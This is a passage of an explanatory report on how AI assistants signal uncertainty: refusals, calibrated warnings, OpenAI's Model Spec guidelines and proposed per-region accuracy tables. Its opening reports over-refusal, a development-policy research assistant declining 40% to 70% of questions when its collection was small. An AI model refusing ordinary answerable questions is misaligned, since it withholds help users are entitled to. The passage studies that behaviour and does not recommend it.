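Karnatak and colleagues describe a related problem with refusals. A research assistant for development policy, built on World Bank reports, declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports, and users saw the refusals as a sign of weakness. After the collection grew to over 4,000 reports and the refusal rate fell below 10%, users began to see refusals as a sign of reliability. The larger collection also made the tool more useful, so the lower refusal rate may not explain the change.

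Ignoring a warning can be reasonable if the warning carries no information. The next table uses invented numbers for a model that gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong.

| Where the warnings appear | Warned answers that are wrong | Other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On all 100 answers | 30 of 100 (30%) | No other answers |
| On 30 answers, chosen by a good confidence signal | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 70 (13%) |
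| On 30 answers, chosen by a signal near chance | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

A reader with the good signal quickly learns that warned answers are worth checking. With the poor signal, warned answers are barely more likely to be wrong than the others, so anyone who checks a few will learn to ignore the warnings. Making warnings rarer therefore helps only if the model can attach them to the answers most likely to be wrong. Warnings about scope partly avoid this problem, because a phrase like "in California" is useful even when the answer is right.

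Karnatak and colleagues propose an interface that lets people move quickly through well-supported, low-stakes answers and slows them down when evidence is sparse or a mistake would be serious. They recommend basing this on signals such as the quality of the documents a system finds, rather than on the model's stated confidence. That could suit questions about thinly represented places, since a search that finds only one old page about Malawian tenancy law is a reason to warn the reader. They haven't tested the proposal with users.

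### Developers' rules and published results

Developers can also write such warnings into their instructions for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company intends its models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists two relevant headings from the early 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty". The first would apply to the tenant's unstated city, and the second when the model is unsure of a rule. Both were guidelines, which OpenAI said users and developers can override. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so these headings describe earlier policy.

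Stating an aim in a guideline doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Many of the instructions in the puzzle experiment could fit more than one piece, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released later in 2025, asked for clarification in only 16.7% of the instruction turns, and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%.

Developers could also publish each model's accuracy and calibration by language and region in its documentation. Karnatak and colleagues argue against reducing trustworthiness to a single score, because a good overall score can hide a failure that affects one community. A single calibration score can hide such a failure too.

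Such tables would be most useful to the organisations that build services on these models. A clinic in Malawi choosing a chatbot needs to know how often each one's answers about Malawian guidelines are wrong when they sound sure, and how many questions would have to go to a nurse instead. The tables would need to report results separately by the language of a question and the place it concerns, and give the number of questions behind each figure. A patient using the clinic's chatbot would probably never see the table, so the clinic would still have to decide which answers to withhold and what warning to put beside the rest.
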